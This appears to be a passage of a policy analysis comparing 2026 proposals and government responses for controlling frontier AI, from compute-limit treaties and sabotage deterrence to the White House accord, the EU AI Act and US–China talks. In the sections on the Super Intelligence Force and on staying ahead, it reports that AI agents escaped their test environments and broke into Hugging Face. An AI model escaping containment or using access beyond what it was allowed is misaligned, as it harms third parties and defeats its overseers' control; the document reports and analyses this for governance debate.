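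In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues for building a brake on AI development before anybody is sure it is needed, because governments that wait will either fail to coordinate or do so by much worse means. Bostrom gave a similar reason for building safeguards in calm times. Both arguments have the same weakness, since a leader could invent an emergency to justify using the brake.

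Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September, with an essay urging companies to slow their release of ever more powerful tools (Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In a second essay he proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building their own successors with no human involved), and pacing in general. The evaluators would mainly give the public knowledge it lacks. A speed limit would need an official who could halt research at a private company.

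OpenAI has also asked for common limits. It wants to restrict how far AI gets ahead of people, and to require every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. It would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity gives regulators a single number, but that number depends on which text they use, and it doesn't directly show whether a model can, for example, hack into a bank.

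OpenAI has a commercial reason to want shared rules. It says that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would remove that disadvantage, though they could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

### A treaty on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Its governance team wants governments to stop AI development well short of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the team drafted a treaty for a coalition led by America and China.

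The treaty works by limiting computation. Training a model requires chips to perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and more operations generally produce a more capable model.

| Operations used to train a model | What the treaty would do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | Allow it |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allow it under monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Ban it |

A lower ceiling of 10²³ operations would apply to *post-training*, the further training that makes a model better at following instructions or solving problems. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is 20 times the treaty's limit for initial training. People could keep using existing models that the coalition judged safe, but nobody could train another on that scale.

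Inspectors can't observe computation from outside a building, so they would track chips instead. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to go into a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen hidden H100s would therefore need about five years to exceed the ban's limit on computation, but only 18 days to train a model that inspectors ought to know about. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, which would help inspectors count new ones, but finding those already sold would be harder.

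A fixed limit also becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, after about two years a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be as good as one that had needed 10²⁵. The drafters would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Enforcing that ban would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because two people can do such research with a whiteboard and the coalition would have to rely partly on informers.

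Members could impose sanctions on a country that refused to stop, then turn to sabotage, and as a last resort destroy its data centres, even if that country had never joined. The drafters admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. If it did, the governments the coalition most needed to restrain would also be the ones enforcing its rules, which is the problem that defeated the atomic plans of 1946.

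### Sabotage or a single project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed relying on deterrence instead of a treaty. They argued that a great power would act to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance through AI. It would spy on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. No state would make the attempt if all of them expected this response. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

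Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan creates no world authority, but it gives a great deal of discretion to intelligence services, which are among the least accountable parts of any government. These services would also have to identify dangerous projects correctly. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is close to superintelligence, and spies judge each project correctly 95% of the time. On average they would raise 0.95 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones, so half the alarms would be false. The plan recommends clear communication between governments to reduce such mistakes, but a government that bombed the wrong building might still start a war.

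Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, and called for a change from the industry's "default path" (VOA). Will Fithian, a statistician quoted in Common Dreams, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

Other proposals would replace the race with one international project. In 2023 the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work and share the benefits of the consortium's. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examined a looser model based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. America dominated Intelsat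 at first, but other members held shares and votes.

A single joint project to build advanced AI would end the race among its members and give them more time to work on safety. It would also remove the rivals who might expose an AI-assisted seizure of power. If the project included only the United States and its allies, the race with China, which is the most dangerous part, would continue.

### A strong and smart president

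Leaders' actual responses have been much more modest. One can judge a response by whether it gives anyone the legal power to stop a dangerous project, and whether that person has access to the knowledge they would need. Because some of the harm may come after today's leaders are gone, it also matters how long the arrangement will last and whether anyone can question or remove the people in charge.

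On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) objects that Trump is treating legislators and regulators as inadequate, and the president as the one person entitled to deal with AI for everyone else. Cash once served in the CIA and now leads a group of former security officials who oppose Trump on such questions, but the objection would apply to any president.

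A president has some legal power over AI. In October 2023, Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in 2025. So a president can demand information without waiting for Congress, but the next one can cancel the requirement. Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor may not be strong or smart, and even a brilliant president would know only what companies and officials chose to report.

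In practice, the administration relies on slightly more than one man's judgement. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). A month's access is useful, but developers may refuse to give it. A coalition of campaign groups then asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because Congress needed to see it to write a law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

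### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

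The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal duties. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or set the tests, and the auditors report to the company's board. The accord covers how safely companies work but doesn't limit how fast they work. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

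The accord still has some value because six companies have agreed to the same minimum, and a board that ignored a bad audit would find it hard to explain why in court after an accident. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and Congress could hold them to that.

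In early October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the personnel director Scott Kupor. They coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force has no budget and no authority from Congress.

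The Force's members do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, which can demand documents by law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. Stan points out that Ferguson is therefore investigating two of the companies the Force is supposed to coordinate with. That could make the Force better informed, but it also lets one official treat companies leniently if they please the president and harshly if they don't.

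### The case for staying ahead

Trump's administration has a serious argument for this light approach. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese companies could catch up, and America would lose its security and its bargaining power. Trump told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

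In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the accord as quicker than years of rule-making by agencies that move far more slowly than AI. He also thinks companies should use at least 75% of their computing power to serve customers and researchers, and less to make AI improve itself. He wants AI to help cure cancer, which kills about 600,000 Americans a year.

If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60,000 more deaths, or about one American in 5,700. But the delay would still save more American lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.02 percentage points. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Even if his estimate is too high, a year spent on safety might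 reduce the risk by more than 0.02 points. This calculation leaves out AI's other benefits, as well as people in other countries and future generations.

The argument about China is stronger, but it is a reason not to slow down unilaterally, not a reason to refuse a joint slowdown that each side could verify. It also holds only if the leading country can control what it builds. Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI.

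The administration has been willing to impose binding restrictions where it worries about China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The American government can therefore restrict AI when it wants to, but it has so far left American companies to restrict their own.

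### Europe's fines and the leaders' appeal

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with serious risks to assess and reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

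Courts can overturn the Commission's fines, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission. The law also stays in force when governments change. Its main weakness is that it mainly covers models that companies sell or release in Europe. A system that an American company used only inside its laboratory might fall largely outside it, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test. Companies that released their models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

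Other leaders have asked for something similar worldwide. On 21 September, twenty-two of them signed an appeal launched by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). They called for testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also raised the possibility of an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and summon governments when AI passed certain thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The leaders of America, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)).

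The appeal binds nobody and doesn't specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It is also oddly modest, because it calls on companies to adopt "mandatory" testing when only governments can make testing mandatory, and most of the signatories lead governments. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, made this point on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. He urged every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Kenya alone would have little influence, but the signatories together represent a market that no company would want to lose.

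The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage AI and rejected global control of it (Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. On 23 September Altman and Amodei, who lead two American AI companies, briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards, a position closer to Guterres's than to Trump's.

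### Trump and Xi

China already makes companies register public chatbots with a regulator and test them first, though many of the tests concern political content. Its government has described American calls to slow down as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Chinese leaders have some reason to be suspicious, because America is ahead and is restricting their supply of chips.

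Even so, when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

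The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump they should keep AI under human control, a broader and vaguer idea (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

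Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said it covered the launch of any "major military operation". Letting an AI system choose its own targets in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. In November 2024, the White House published a narrower commitment by Biden and Xi to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

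Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because other countries can't see whether a person or a program approved an air strike. A person may also be involved in name only. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on whatever the machine recommends. Both armies have reason to want faster decisions. On 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

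IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid improvements in AI and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The nuclear record suggests that leaders keep promises that others can check, so technical work on verification would be a sensible first step. Governments could do it now without agreeing to any limit.

### How the responses compare

| Response | Legal power | Access to knowledge | Time horizon | Accountability |
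|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump as the guardrail | Some, under older laws | What aides and companies tell him | To January 2029 | Voters, Congress and courts |
| Order of June 2026 | None over unwilling companies | Up to 30 days with a model | Until a president revokes it | Weak while the review framework is secret |
| White House accord | None | Auditors who report to company boards | No end date, but companies can leave | Mostly within each company |
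| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Good, through its members' agencies | As long as Trump wants it | To Trump and his chief of staff |
| EU AI Act | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Documents and the Commission's own tests | Until the EU changes the law | Courts and Parliament |
| Appeal by 22 leaders | None | None yet | Long, if the institution is created | Each leader's own voters |
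| US–China talks | None | Incident reports, still undefined | As long as relations hold | Weak, since part is unwritten |

The European law does best on every test, but most frontier models come from America and China, where Europe has less power over developers. The American government has jurisdiction over its laboratories but no law that clearly lets it stop them. A president who learned that a company was about to lose control of a model would probably have to ask the chief executive to stop, or stretch an emergency law to cover the case.

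### What voters say

In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The bill would have much more legal power than the accord. But the agency could attract people who want to control their rivals, so much would depend on who could inspect and overrule it.

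Not all critics of the industry want this. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, doesn't believe superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger comes from the people who control existing AI. If she is right, a powerful new agency under a bad president could do more harm than the AI itself.

Polls suggest that the public is more willing than its leaders to restrict advanced AI. Thayer, who supports the administration, cites a September poll in which most Americans, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and another in which 63% believed that the technology could destroy humanity. He doesn't give the wording of either question, which matters because wording can change the result. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be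 developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines two positions, since the first implies a permanent ban and the second a licensing system. "Proven safe" is also easy to agree with, and adding "even if China builds it first" to the question might well have produced a lower figure.

The institute set similar conditions in an open letter the same year, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter by the time the Center for AI Safety described it. The proposal is close to the rule Jonas relayed in 1987, under which dangerous technologies would stay forbidden until special legislation allowed them.

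Still, a poll shows only that people like an idea, and American voters have often neglected protection against disasters they can't see. A president could reasonably doubt that they would still support a halt once it cost them money. But he could also use these figures to argue for limits, at less political risk than Canada's Liberals took when they raised pension contributions.

### Miami

The next chance for leaders to reach an agreement is the G20 summit, which Trump is due to host at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). America has narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy, and innovation in AI and other technologies (NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*). Reuters expects Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. Given the summit's agenda, any progress on limiting AI is more likely to come from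 their meeting than from the summit.
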